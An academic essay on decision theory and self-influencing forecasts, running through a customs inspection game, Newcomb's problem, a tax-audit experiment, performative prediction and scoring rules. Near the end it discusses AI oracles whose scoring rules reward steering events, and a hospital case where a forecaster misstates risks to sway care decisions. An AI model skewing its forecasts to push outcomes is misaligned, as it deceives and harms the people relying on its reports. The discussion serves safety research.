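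Whether the office would want to make such a promise depends on why it values finds. If each hidden shipment that gets through costs the office 100, its average loss per shipment is 20 in equilibrium and only 8.2 under the promise. But if it instead receives a reward of 100 for each find, it breaks even in equilibrium and loses 8.2 per shipment under the promise. It would do much better to announce an inspection rate of 39 per cent, because everyone would then hide goods and the office would gain 31.2 per shipment. Rewarding inspectors for finding hidden goods may therefore give them a reason to keep traders hiding them.

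Without a binding promise, the two sides may take a long time to reach the equilibrium, where neither has further reason to adjust. When the government doubles the penalty, the office is still inspecting 40 per cent of shipments, so hiding costs 80 and most traders stop. Suppose hiding falls to 5 per cent. A hundred inspections then cost 2,000 and turn up five hidden shipments, worth 500 in total, so the office cuts back. Once it inspects fewer than 20 per cent of shipments, hiding becomes cheaper than declaring again, and traders return to it. The rates of inspection and hiding may keep rising and falling around the equilibrium without settling. Someone who measured the policy's effect in its first few months would find a large fall in hiding that might be gone a year later.

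## What the record of past responses can settle

A trader who doesn't know what rule the customs office follows can still find out how often it has inspected shipments. This frequency, counted over a stated class of past cases, is a base rate.

Suppose 1,000 traders use the port and a third of them hide their goods. The office can't tell which ones, but it can estimate how many from the missing duty. It inspects at a rate of 0.1 plus 0.6 times the share of traders who hide, so the inspection rate on record is 30 per cent. As in the original case, declaring costs 40 and a hidden shipment costs 100 if the office inspects it, so the expected cost of hiding is 30.

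The forecast still depends slightly on the trader's own choice, because she is one of the thousand. But if she switches from declaring to hiding, the inspection rate rises by only 0.6/1000 = 0.0006, which adds 0.06 to her expected cost. This is far less than the 10 she saves, so she can treat the expected cost of hiding as fixed at 30 and hide. In a port with three traders, one of whom hides, the rate is also 0.3, but a second hider would raise it to 0.5. If a declaring trader there relied on the record and switched to hiding, she would expect a cost of 30 but face an expected cost of 50.

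The figure of 0.06 includes only what her choice causes. Under EDT, she may also have to treat her choice as evidence about the other traders, if she thinks they read the same figures and reason as she does. If deciding to hide made her think that more than half of them hide, rather than a third, hiding would have an expected cost above 40 and she should declare.

### When everyone uses the same record

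At a rate of 0.3, two thirds of the traders declared even though hiding was cheaper. Presumably some declared because the law required it, and others had never seen the figures. If all of them read the record and acted on it, they would all hide, and the rate would rise to 0.7. The next year they would see the 0.7 and all declare, so the rate would fall to 0.1. Each year's record would be accurate but would give a wrong forecast for the following year, as the journal's corrected forecasts did.

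A base rate is most useful when most people ignore it. Hiding costs less than declaring as long as fewer than half of all traders hide, so up to about 166 of the 667 who now declare could switch to hiding without making the advice to hide wrong.

Averaging over more years doesn't solve the problem. If traders use the average of all past years, starting from 0.3, the yearly rate alternates between 0.7 and 0.1, and the average gradually approaches the break-even rate of 0.4. But the traders hide when the rate is 0.7 and declare when it is 0.1, so they pay 70 and 40 in alternate years.

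### Two offices with the same average

An overall rate of 30 per cent can also come from an office that predicts what individual traders will do. Suppose it inspects 70 per cent of those who hide and 10 per cent of those who declare. If a third of all traders hide, the overall rate is again 30 per cent.

| | Office that responds to the total | Office that predicts individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden shipments inspected | 90 of 300 | 210 of 300 |
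| Declared shipments inspected | 180 of 600 | 60 of 600 |
| All shipments inspected | 270 of 900 | 270 of 900 |

Hiding has an expected cost of 30 with the first office. With the second, the expected cost given that the trader hides is 70. She should hide from the first office and, according to EDT, declare to the second. Only a record that separates past responses by whether the trader hid or declared can distinguish the two offices.

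Under CDT, she should declare to the second office if it chooses whom to inspect at the gate. If it works from last night's list and she regards herself as a typical trader, her probability of being on the list is 0.3, so she should hide.

The split record is also hard to obtain, because customs doesn't know what was in the lorries it never opened. Suppose it opened 270 of 900 lorries and found hidden goods in 210 of them. There may have been 300 traders hiding goods, of whom it caught 70 per cent. But the record would be the same if 700 traders were hiding goods and customs opened 30 per cent of all lorries at random, finding 210 with hidden goods and 60 without. Customs could distinguish the two cases by opening a random sample of lorries and comparing how often it finds hidden goods there with how often it usually does.

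### Levi's missing base rates

The usual story of Newcomb's problem describes the predictor only as usually right, which leaves a similar gap. In *Newcomb's many problems* (1978, first published in 1975), Levi argued that without base rates the story doesn't specify a single decision problem. "Usually right" could describe either of the two probabilities he warned against confusing.

Suppose two predictors each test a million people. Whichever choice they predict, they are right nine times in ten. One predicts one-boxing for half the people, and the other predicts it for 100.

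| | Predicts one box for 500,000 people | Predicts one box for 100 people |
|---|---|---|
| Took one box, as predicted | 450,000 | 90 |
| Took both, though he predicted one | 50,000 | 10 |
| Took one box, though he predicted both | 50,000 | 99,990 |
| Took both, as predicted | 450,000 | 899,910 |
| **Choice given the prediction:** predictions of each kind that came true | 90% | 90% |
| **Correct given the choice:** one-boxers he predicted correctly | 90% | 0.09% |
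| **Correct given the choice:** two-boxers he predicted correctly | 90% | 99.999% |
| Average payoff from one box | $900,000 | $899 |
| Average payoff from both boxes | $101,000 | $1,011 |

EDT recommends taking one box with the first predictor and both boxes with the second, although the predictors are equally accurate. The second predictor almost never fills the opaque box, so nearly everyone who takes only that box finds it empty. CDT recommends taking both boxes with either predictor, so the missing base rates affect only EDT's recommendation here. In the original customs case, they affect CDT's as well.

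Philosophers can avoid the ambiguity by stating the predictor's accuracy for each choice. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, sets the probability of a full box at 0.9 if the agent takes one box and 0.1 if she takes both. This answers Levi's complaint about the story but doesn't explain how the agent could learn these probabilities. A track record like Cassandra's isn't enough, because it only counts how many predictions came true.

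*The Dr. Psycho Paradox and Newcomb's Problem* uses a safer method for a puzzle about a predictor who may have poisoned an apple. It starts with four probabilities, one for each combination of a choice and a correct or incorrect prediction, and derives the conditional probabilities from them. The expected values are then the same whether one calculates them from the prediction's accuracy or the apple's state. In the customs case, the four corresponding numbers are how many hidden shipments customs inspected, how many declared shipments it inspected, and how many of each it didn't.

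### Which past cases count

Even when the record is split by choice, it averages over traders who differ from one another. Suppose the second office draws up its list by looking at traders' debts rather than studying their character, and traders in debt are more likely to hide.

| | Hidden shipments inspected | Declared shipments inspected |
|---|---|---|
| Traders in debt | 208 of 260 (80%) | 32 of 40 (80%) |
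| Traders without debts | 2 of 40 (5%) | 28 of 560 (5%) |
| All traders | 210 of 300 (70%) | 60 of 600 (10%) |

The bottom row is the same as before, but within each of the other rows the office inspects hidden and declared shipments at the same rate. A trader without debts should hide, because the row for traders like her gives a cost of 5. If she used the bottom row, she would expect hiding to cost 70 and would declare. A trader in debt should declare, because hiding costs her 80. EDT and CDT agree about both traders, as they did about traders who knew their category in Neal's version.

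She also belongs to many other classes, such as wine importers, customers of a particular carrier and people who travel on Mondays, and each has its own inspection rate. Deciding which class to use for her is known as the reference-class problem. The narrowest class with a reliable rate seems a sensible choice, but narrower classes contain fewer cases, and the narrowest, which contains only today's shipment, has no record yet. The 5 per cent for hiders without debts rests on two inspections, and two more would have doubled it.

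To decide between hiding and declaring, though, she needs a class in which traders who hide and traders who declare were equally likely to be on the list, not the narrowest class. Grouping traders by debt gives her such a class here, but she would have to know or guess that debt was what the office looked at.

### Knowing one's own motives

A trader can look up her debts, but the tickle defence of EDT, mentioned earlier in connection with smoking, relies on evidence that an agent finds by introspection. In Huttegger's illustration, an agent feels a tickle in her little finger if and only if the predictor has put the million in the box. Once she knows whether the tickle is there, taking one box gives her no further evidence about the money, so EDT, like CDT, recommends taking both.

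Real predictors don't cause tickles, but Ellery Eells argued that a rational agent always has something equivalent, which he called a metatickle. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If someone can predict the agent's choice, there is a common cause that influences both the prediction and the choice.
2. If she is rational, this cause can influence her choice only through her beliefs and desires.
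3. She knows what her beliefs and desires are.
4. Given that knowledge, her act tells her nothing more about the common cause, and so nothing more about the prediction.

A correlation in the population may be irrelevant to a trader's own case. Suppose desperate traders tend to hide and the office looks for signs of desperation. A trader already knows how desperate she is before she decides, so she learns nothing more about it from her choice. Richard Jeffrey defended a version of this argument that doesn't involve a common cause. He held that an agent acts on the beliefs and desires she has at the end of deliberation, and that by then her act adds no evidence to them.

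Huw Price reached a similar conclusion without requiring the agent to examine her motives. He took up Frank Ramsey's claim that any present choice of ours "is (for us) irrelevant to any past event". On this view, other people can treat the trader's act as a sign of what was on last night's list, but she can't while she is choosing. *Egan and Agents* discusses Price's defence as an alternative to its own use of fictitious equal probabilities, and argues that its own solution still works if one accepts Price's main premises.

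Ramsey's claim has the same drawback as Gaifman's independence requirement. Even if 80 per cent of past hiders had been on the list, a trader would have to ignore that record when making her own choice, though she could use it to forecast what would happen to anyone else. Eells's defence is less sweeping because its reason for ignoring the record could turn out to be false in her case.

### Does deliberation remove the correlation?

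Brian Skyrms objected that an agent may never reach the state of mind that Eells and Jeffrey described. The Newcomb version of the customs case illustrates the difficulty. The office holds every shipment on its list, at a cost of 100 to the trader, and declaring costs her 10. Let g be the probability that she is on the list given that she hides, minus the probability given that she declares. Under EDT, hiding costs 100g − 10 more than declaring. If the office is right 80 per cent of the time, g is 0.6 and she should declare. She should hide only if g is below 0.1.

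Skyrms assumed, following Eells and Jeffrey, that the gap closes as the agent becomes certain what she will do. He also assumed that she leans towards whichever act currently looks better. Let p be her probability of hiding, and suppose the gap is 2.4p(1 − p), which is 0.6 when she is undecided and zero when she is certain. Starting undecided, she leans towards declaring, and the gap narrows until it reaches 0.1 at p of about 0.044, where the two acts look equally good. She stops there, nearly sure that she will declare but with what Skyrms called "nagging Eellsian doubts". She would become certain to hide only if she started with p above about 0.956.

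Eells replied that people feel some urgency to decide and so avoid getting stuck. Huttegger objects that how much someone minds delay should count among her preferences, not as part of the mechanics of her deliberation. He also doubts that urgency alone would push her towards taking both boxes.

Huttegger's model changes Skyrms's assumption about the gap between the two conditional probabilities. If the gap closes because the agent is learning about her own attitudes, it can close while she is still undecided. Huttegger therefore lets the probabilities move towards each other throughout deliberation and assumes that they stay equal once they meet. Suppose the gap halves each round and p changes by 0.005 for each unit of difference in cost.

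| Round | Gap | Extra cost of hiding | p at start of round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 50.0 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.300 | 20.0 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 0.150 | 5.0 | 0.150 |
| 4 | 0.075 | −2.5 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.038 | −6.3 | 0.138 |
| 6 | 0.019 | −8.1 | 0.169 |

The trader leans towards declaring for three rounds, then turns back, and by round 23 she is certain to hide. In Skyrms's model, she would have stopped deliberating as soon as the costs were equal. Huttegger asks why a rational person would stop then, when her choice is still correlated with the list and she could learn more. He also shows that such a stopping point is fragile in his model, because if the gap narrows even slightly further, hiding looks better and her inclination starts to shift again.

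David Lewis's objection to the tickle defence applies here too. He accepted that a fully rational agent with complete self-knowledge can't face a Newcomb problem, but thought that decision theory should also advise people who are only partly rational. Their choices may be influenced by something besides their beliefs and desires, or they may not know how strong their beliefs and desires are until they act. Huttegger replies that every decision theory idealizes. CDT, for instance, requires an agent to identify and weigh all the relevant causal relationships. He aims to compare the best versions of the two theories, and treats whether people can follow them as a separate question.

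That reply defends the comparison but doesn't help a trader deciding whether to trust the record. Her choice depends on whether the gap falls below 0.1. If it stops at 0.2, hiding still costs 10 more than declaring, and an EDT trader declares. Huttegger concedes that deliberation may cycle without settling, or that the predictor may know something about how she decides that she can't discover by reflection. In that case, he says, she doesn't regard herself as acting with "integrity", because she thinks that something besides her beliefs, desires and decision rule will affect her choice. He considers this situation special and uncomfortable, and thinks a CDT agent in it may choose correctly for the wrong reasons. But it doesn't seem especially rare. Most people have habits they are unaware of, and an office that wanted to predict them would have good reason to study those habits.

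A more detailed record could test whether Eells's assumption holds for a particular office. Someone could ask traders about their motives just before they choose, and compare how often hiders and declarers with the same motives were on the list. If the two rates were equal, a trader who knew her motives could ignore the overall correlation. If hiders were still on the list more often, knowing her motives wouldn't be enough to justify ignoring it.

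### Beliefs that the record never tests

Records also have gaps where nobody has tried an act. Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for the analysis of self-confirming policies*, study agents who face the same kind of decision repeatedly and learn only from the results of what they do. An act and a set of beliefs form a self-confirming equilibrium if they satisfy two conditions:

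- **Confirmed beliefs.** The agent's beliefs agree with the long-run frequencies that her act produces.
- **Subjective best reply.** Given those beliefs, no other act has a higher expected utility.

Neither condition requires her to be right about what would happen if she did something else. The idea comes from work by Pierpaolo Battigalli (1987) and by Drew Fudenberg and David Levine (1993).

In an example from the paper, a woman bets repeatedly on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn. The urn holds 45 black balls, 35 green and 10 yellow, but she doesn't know this. She wins one euro if she names the right colour, and learns only whether she has won. If she keeps betting on green, she wins about 39 per cent of the time. That is better than one in three, so she may conclude that green is the most common colour and keep betting on it forever. She would have won half the time by betting on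 black, but she may have tried it at first and given up after some bad luck.

The FixDT trader who wrongly settled on 0.7 was in this position, and all the traders at a port could be too. Suppose they all believe that customs opens 70 per cent of hidden shipments, so they all declare and pay 40. The record then contains only declared shipments, and it is consistent with any belief about hidden ones. If customs would open only 30 per cent of them, each trader pays 10 more than hiding would cost her on average. She could find this out by hiding a few shipments, but she expects each test to cost 70 instead of 40.

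The office can be misled in the same way. According to the table of debts, it opened 240 shipments belonging to traders in debt and found hidden goods in 208 of them. It opened only 30 belonging to other traders and found hidden goods in two. These results might lead it to stop inspecting traders without debts. If those traders then began to hide more, the office's inspections would not reveal the change, and it would keep finding hidden goods only among traders in debt.

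Battigalli and colleagues apply the idea to a central bank that chooses average inflation and observes inflation and unemployment. If the bank keeps its policy fixed, it can't learn how much the policy itself affects unemployment, even from perfect long-run data. Its data can therefore match its expectations even if it keeps inflation too high because it wrongly believes that this reduces unemployment. The same can happen if it holds average inflation at zero because it wrongly believes there is no trade-off to exploit.

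Experiments are the obvious remedy, but according to the paper, large social experiments can be very expensive, and small ones may not show what would happen if a government adopted the policy for everyone. A customs office can experiment more easily than a central bank because it can open a few lorries at random from every class of trader without changing its whole policy. The trader has no test this easy, so she depends on what other people have tried and recorded.

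### How firms respond to a stated audit rate

Whether a published record stays accurate depends partly on how people use it. The standard economic model of tax evasion, which Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo published in 1972, assumes that a firm decides how much income to hide by weighing the tax it would save against the risk of a penalty. In the basic model, the probability of an audit does not depend on how much the firm hides. Allingham and Sandmo also considered a special case in which hiding more makes an audit more likely.

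Bergolo, Ceni and colleagues (2019), in *Tax Audits as Scarecrows*, tested the model in Uruguay with the help of the national tax authority. According to its records, the probability of an audit over three years averaged 11.7 per cent, and firms it caught paid the missing tax plus a penalty of 30.6 per cent. On these figures, hiding 100 in tax saves the firm 100 with probability 0.883 and costs it an extra 30.6 with probability 0.117, an average gain of about 85. The basic model therefore predicts that firms will hide everything, even if they are fairly risk-averse. Estimates put actual evasion of value added tax (VAT) at about 26 per cent.

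In August 2015 the authority sent certified letters to 20,440 small and medium-sized firms. Most of these firms were in the main experiment. Some received a standard letter with general information about tax, and others received the same letter with one added paragraph, chosen at random.

| Added paragraph | Letters delivered | Change in VAT paid, first year | Second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit probability and penalty rate | 10,272 | +7.0% | About half as large |
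| Evading tax doubles the chance of an audit | 2,039 | +7.1% | About half as large |
| Public services that the missing tax could fund | 2,017 | +5.1% | +0.4% |

The changes are relative to the 2,064 firms that received the standard letter. Firms that learned about audits paid more tax, which seems to support the model, but two further tests suggest that they weren't calculating.

In a survey nine months later, firms that had received no figures put the probability of an audit at 40.7 per cent on average, more than three times the true rate. Firms that had received the figures put it at 35.2 per cent. The letter therefore seems to have lowered firms' estimates while increasing the tax they paid.

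In a footnote, the paper acknowledges a weakness in this test. Evasion attracts audits, so a firm that had started paying more tax could reasonably expect fewer of them. The lower estimate might therefore come from the firms' better behaviour rather than the letter's figures. Only about a quarter of the invited firms responded to the survey, and the comparison rests on 365 firms that had received the figures and 137 that hadn't.

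The second test avoids this problem by varying the figures themselves. For each firm, the researchers drew a random sample of 50 similar firms and told the firm the audit rate in that sample. The rates were true of each sample but ranged by chance from 2 to 25 per cent. If firms were calculating, those that saw 25 per cent should have paid much more than those that saw 2 per cent. The researchers' preferred version of the model, adjusted to fit the actual level of evasion, predicts that each extra percentage point raises payments by about 4.5 per cent. The measured change was −0.06 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.54 to 0.41. The size of the penalty made no detectable difference either. Firms may not have fully believed the letters, but the results contradict the model even if firms moved their estimates by only a tenth of a point for each point stated.

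The authority also wrote to a separate group of high-risk firms, telling half of them that it would audit 25 per cent of their group the next year and the other half that it would audit 50 per cent, and it committed itself to both rates. The firms told 50 per cent paid an estimated 5 per cent more, but that difference could easily be due to chance. This is weaker evidence that firms ignore probabilities, because 5 per cent isn't much less than the whole effect of the other audit letters.

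Bergolo and colleagues conclude that audits work like scarecrows. The thought of an audit frightens people into paying, and they largely disregard how likely it is. The researchers reject the explanation that the letters merely reminded firms of audits, because a reminder should wear off quickly and shouldn't make an audit rate of 2 per cent as effective as one of 25 per cent. Their evidence for fear is less direct and comes mostly from other studies.

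The experiment also has a small reference-class problem. To support the claim that evading tax doubles the chance of an audit, the authority compared firms its scores marked as likely evaders with firms not marked that way, and found that it had audited the first group about twice as often. This comparison shows how audit rates differ with suspicion rather than with actual evasion. An honest firm with a suspicious profile may already face the higher rate, while an evader with an innocent profile may face the lower one. Audit rates also varied with firm size, from 8.2 per cent for the smallest fifth of firms to 13.4 per cent for the largest fifth, around the average of 11.7 per cent.

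If traders behave like these firms, a base rate is more likely to stay accurate after publication than the earlier example suggested. The port's 30 per cent figure stopped being accurate because every trader who read it calculated that hiding was cheaper. Traders who respond to the mention of inspections rather than to the number would hide about as often after reading 0.2 as after reading 0.3, so publishing the correct figure wouldn't make it wrong. But the experiment measured only what firms paid, not how the authority changed its audits in response. It also excluded the largest firms, which are the most likely to employ someone to do the calculation.

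## Forecasts trained on the outcomes they influence

When publishing a forecast makes it out of date, the forecaster can collect new data and forecast again. Machine learning researchers call this retraining, and many organizations do it routinely. But if the old forecast changed the data, the new one will too. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) asked when repeated retraining stops changing the forecast, and whether the final forecast is a good one.

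The word "performative" comes from the philosophy of language. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that someone who says "I apologize" is making an apology, not describing one. The survey gives the example of a navigation system that sends everyone leaving a concert down the same side road, which is then no longer the fastest route. Sometimes the effect is intended. Some American school districts predict which students are unlikely to graduate so that they can help them, and the prediction turns out wrong if the help works.

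### Stable and optimal forecasts

Let θ stand for the settings of a forecasting model. The distribution map D is a response rule that takes a model θ and returns D(θ), the distribution of outcomes the forecaster will observe if that model is in use. A loss function ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model does on one observation z, and E stands for the average.

Performative risk: PR(θ) = E ℓ(z; θ), with z from D(θ)

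Performatively optimal model: the θ with the lowest PR(θ)

Performatively stable model: a model θ* such that no other θ has a lower E ℓ(z; θ), with z from D(θ*)

A model is optimal if it performs best when each model is evaluated on the outcomes it would itself produce. A model θ* is stable if no other model performs better on the outcomes that θ* produces, so a forecaster who retrains it on those outcomes gets the same model back.

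Suppose the port publishes a forecast t of the share of traders who will hide their goods. The customs office reads it and inspects each shipment with probability 0.1 + 0.6t. A hidden shipment costs the trader 100 if the office inspects it, so the expected cost of hiding is 10 + 60t, and a trader hides her goods if she owes more than that. Of the traders, 40% owe less than 10, 50% owe amounts spread evenly between 10 and 70, and 10% owe more than 70. The share who hide their goods is then 0.6 − 0.5t.

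The port counts each trader as 1 if she hides and 0 if she declares, and its loss is the squared difference between that number and its forecast t. If a share s of the traders hide, the average loss is s(1 − s) + (s − t)². The term s(1 − s) measures how unpredictable a single trader is, and (s − t)² is the penalty for getting the share wrong. The observed share is the forecast that minimizes the loss on any given data, so retraining means printing last year's share.

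| Year | Forecast | Share who hide |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.375 |
| 5 | 0.375 | 0.4125 |

The forecasts approach 0.4, which is stable because 40 per cent of the traders hide when the port prints that forecast. The average loss is then 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24.

To find the optimal forecast, we substitute s = 0.6 − 0.5t into the loss, which gives PR(t) = 0.6 − 1.7t + 2t². This is lowest at t = 0.425, where the loss is 0.23875. But at that forecast only 38.75 per cent of the traders hide, so the port overstates the share by 3.75 percentage points. The higher forecast leads to more inspections, which deter some traders from hiding. This moves the share further from one half and makes the traders easier to predict. The forecast error adds 0.0014 to the loss, while the greater predictability reduces it by 0.0027.

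Kehrenberg and colleagues consider the optimum usually the more desirable target because it has the lowest risk. But it is a strange target for anyone who reads the forecast to learn how many traders hide. It is also harder to verify. The port can confirm that 0.4 is stable by printing it and counting the hiders, but confirming that 0.425 is optimal requires knowing what would happen at every other forecast.

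### When retraining settles

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues proved that retraining converges under three conditions, each of which involves a number.

- The distribution map has sensitivity ε if moving the model by one unit moves the distribution of outcomes by at most ε. They measure the movement by the earth mover's distance, the least amount of probability, multiplied by the distance it travels, that turns one distribution into the other. At the port, raising the forecast by 0.1 turns 5 per cent of the traders from hiding to declaring, so ε is 0.5.
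- The loss is strongly convex, with strength γ, if it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere. Each set of data then has a single best model, and the loss rises at a minimum rate as one moves away from it. For the port's squared loss, γ is 2.
- The loss is smooth, with constant β, if its slope changes by at most β when either the model or the data change by one unit. For squared loss, β is also 2.

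If ε is less than γ/β, there is exactly one stable model, and retraining reaches it from any starting point. Each round multiplies the distance to that model by at most εβ/γ. This is because two models one unit apart produce data at most ε apart, so the slopes of the loss differ by at most εβ. Since the loss curves by at least γ, its lowest point then moves by at most εβ/γ. At the port, εβ/γ is 0.5, which is why the error halved every year, from 0.2 to 0.1 to 0.05.

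Now suppose the duties are closer together. Twelve per cent of the traders owe less than 10 and the rest owe amounts spread evenly between 10 and 54. The share who hide is then 0.88 − 1.2t, or zero once t passes about 0.73. The stable forecast is still 0.4, but the sensitivity is 1.2, above the limit of 1. If the port starts at 0.41, retraining gives 0.388, then 0.414, then 0.383, and the swings grow until the forecast alternates between 0 and 0.88. An optimal forecast still exists, at about 0.435, with a loss of 0.236.

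The port could avoid the swings by moving only halfway to the new figure each year. It would go from 0.41 to 0.399, then almost exactly to 0.4 the year after. Treutlein and Hudson show that, for a forecast of a single probability, updating in small enough steps leads to a nearby consistent forecast if the slope of the response at that forecast is less than 1. This condition covers every downward slope, however steep, but not the middle solution under the easy-target rule, where the response rises faster than the forecast.

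Retraining can fail if any one of the three conditions is missing. In one counterexample, the loss is linear, so the best model is always at one end of the permitted range. Even the slightest influence on the data then makes retraining alternate between the two ends forever. In another example, the outcome is 1 if the forecast is below one half and 0 otherwise. Bob, in Askell's example, responds to predictions of his acts in the same way. Retraining makes the forecast alternate between 1 and 0, and no forecast is stable. The optimal forecast is exactly one half, although Bob never acts when he hears it.

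Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues also showed that the distance between a stable model and an optimal one is at most 2Lε/γ, where L is the most that the loss can change when an observation changes by one unit. This guarantees that the two are close when the influence is weak. For the port's first set of duties, however, the bound is 0.5, half the range of possible forecasts, while the actual distance is 0.025.

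The framework also assumes that outcomes depend only on the current model. Traders who remembered last year's forecast, or had learned that the port exaggerates, would violate this assumption. If they came to read 0.425 as 0.3875, the share who hide would no longer be 0.6 − 0.5t, and the port would have to find a new optimum.

### Calibrated forecasts for any response rule

A forecaster who often says 0.4 is calibrated if the event happens on 40 per cent of those occasions. Someone like Bob can prevent calibration by waiting for each forecast and then doing the opposite. In 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed that a forecaster can defeat such an opponent by choosing at random between nearby figures. The opponent may know how likely she is to choose each figure, but he must choose the outcome before he learns which one she has drawn. Over a long enough run, she can make her calibration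 error as small as she likes, whatever he does.

A public forecast doesn't have this protection, because people see the figure before they act. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, shows that a forecaster can still be calibrated in a slightly weaker sense. One suitable method works as follows:

1. For each figure she might publish, the forecaster adds up her past errors, giving more weight to occasions when she published something similar.
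2. She publishes a figure for which the total is zero. If there is none, she publishes 0 or 1, depending on the direction of the errors.
3. She observes the outcome, adds the new error to her record and repeats the process.
4. After n rounds, she stops learning. From then on, she picks one of her n earlier forecasting rules at random each time she needs a forecast.

This works for any response rule, including one with jumps, as long as the outcomes are bounded. The forecaster chooses in advance which tests her forecasts must pass. If the only test compares the average forecast with the average outcome, she achieves what Simon, and Grunberg and Modigliani, proved possible for continuous responses. Further tests can require the averages to match within a group, such as wine importers, or over the rounds when the forecast is high. Her error on each test shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n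 is the number of rounds, so four times as many rounds halve it. The earlier proofs showed only that a correct forecast existed, and most later methods for finding one needed a response without jumps.

Under the suspicion rule, no single forecast of the inspection rate is consistent when identical traders all switch at 0.4 and never randomize. But the journal can still be calibrated in the weaker sense. Suppose it prints 0.399 on half of all days and 0.401 on the other half. The office inspects at a rate of 0.7 on the 0.399 days and 0.1 on the 0.401 days, which averages 0.4. The journal is then calibrated for anyone who treats the two figures as the same. The tests in Perdomo's theorem must vary continuously with the forecast, so they can't sharply separate the two figures.

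A trader who acts on the journal's figures hides on the days when it prints 0.399, at an expected cost of 70, and declares on the other days, at a cost of 40. She pays 55 on average, when she could have paid 40 by always declaring. If she alone did the opposite of what the figures suggest, she would pay 25 on average.

Perdomo's own example shows that calibrated forecasts can also be uninformative. Suppose an event has probability p + 0.01 if the forecast p is at most 0.5, and p − 0.01 if it is higher. A forecaster who switches at random between 0.5 and a figure just above it is calibrated in the same sense. Her forecasts are also stable, since no fixed forecast does noticeably better on the outcomes she produces. But the event happens half the time and her forecast barely changes, so it explains none of the variation. Her squared loss is about 0.25, practically the worst available. Always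 forecasting 0, or always forecasting 1, would have given a loss of 0.01.

The example proves that calibration is too weak a standard for a forecaster who can influence events, but it doesn't show that she should forecast 0 or 1. Those forecasts have a low loss because they make nearly everyone do the same thing. If the event is a bank run, it matters a great deal whether nearly everyone withdraws their money or leaves it in the bank. Perdomo notes that a forecaster could instead use a loss that favours good outcomes, though someone then has to decide which outcomes are good.

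### What a score rewards

Employers often pay forecasters by a proper scoring rule, under which a forecaster expects the highest score if she reports what she believes. The port's squared loss, with its sign reversed, is one such rule, and the logarithmic rule used to train language models is another. This guarantee assumes that the report doesn't affect the outcome. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens when it does.

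The port can lower its loss by slightly exaggerating its honest forecast of 0.4. If it prints 0.41, the share of traders who hide falls to 0.395. The error adds 0.0002 to the loss, but the traders' greater predictability subtracts 0.0010. The penalty for a misstatement grows with its square, while the benefit from influencing the outcome grows in proportion to it, so the benefit is larger when the misstatement is small enough.

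Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper rule has this weakness. For each rule, they construct cases with a single consistent forecast where a different forecast scores better, even though the response dampens the forecast's influence. If smooth responses are drawn at random from a suitably general distribution, a consistent forecast inside the range almost never has the best score. For squared loss and two outcomes, the error in the best-scoring forecast is at most the steepness of the response multiplied by that forecast's distance from one half. At the port, this bound is 0.5 × 0.075 = 0.0375, exactly the amount by which the optimal forecast overstates the share.

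They also simulated forecasts over five outcomes, with the response to each forecast drawn at random. Of 1,000 simulations, 948 finished in time. The average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the truth was 0.10, measured as the square root of the summed squared errors in the five probabilities. The distance was above 0.138 in a quarter of the runs. Real responses may not resemble the simple linear ones simulated here, so the figures show only that large errors can occur without contrived cases.

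With two outcomes, a different rule can make the error as small as one likes if the forecaster's influence has a known limit. It does this by making the stakes grow exponentially with the forecast. If the stakes at forecast t grow as e^(Kt), the port's best forecast is off by 0.5/K, so reducing the error to 0.01 requires K = 50. But then a small mistake near two thirds is penalized about 4,000 times as heavily as the same mistake near one half. No employer could sensibly pay an expert this way, and a model trained on such a rule might learn very little about probabilities near one half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any rule with a comparable guarantee has exponentially uneven stakes. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small, and the error that remains is proportional to the forecaster's influence.

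These results matter for oracles, the question-answering AI systems that Heitzig's proposal concerns. A developer might train an oracle on a proper scoring rule, expecting it to learn only to be accurate. If its answers affect events, the rule also rewards it for making events more predictable, and a superhuman forecaster might be very good at that.

A model trained only on historical data has no opportunity to learn to influence outcomes through its forecasts, because they can't change the past. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) lists several ways the behaviour could still arise. A model might search for the forecasts with the highest expected score. Developers or markets might keep the models that score best, regardless of why they score well. A model might also carry over what it learned from historical data to situations where it does have influence.

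Treutlein and Hudson discuss training methods that ignore a forecast's effect on outcomes. With a stop-gradient, the training program calculates how changing the forecast would change the score while treating the outcome's probability as constant. It can then settle only on consistent forecasts. Treutlein and Hudson consider this safer because the program doesn't select among those forecasts for any purpose, though it may still settle on a harmful one. The safeguard can also fail if developers test many training methods and keep the one with the best total score, since that selection counts the model's influence on outcomes.

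### Setting two forecasters against each other

A hospital example in Hudson's paper shows how much harm a high-scoring forecast could do. The hospital gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70 per cent. For one type of patient, the risk is 90 per cent without extra care and 20 per cent with it. The expected losses below use squared loss.

| What the forecaster reports | What the hospital does | Actual risk | Expected loss |
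|---|---|---|---|
| A 90% risk | Gives extra care | 20% | 0.65 |
| A 70% risk | Gives no extra care | 90% | 0.13 |
| 90% without extra care, 20% with it | Gives extra care | 20% | 0.16 |
| 90% without extra care, 95% with it | Gives no extra care | 90% | 0.09 |

If the hospital asks for a single figure, the forecaster scores best by saying exactly 70 per cent, which leaves the patient without extra care. If the hospital asks instead for a conditional forecast for each option, the forecasts affect the patient only through the hospital's decision, but the forecaster can steer that decision. If it claims that extra care is useless, the hospital gives none, and the forecaster scores well on the death rate it predicted without care. In 2010 Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this with a single forecaster if the hospital always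 takes the option that looks best.

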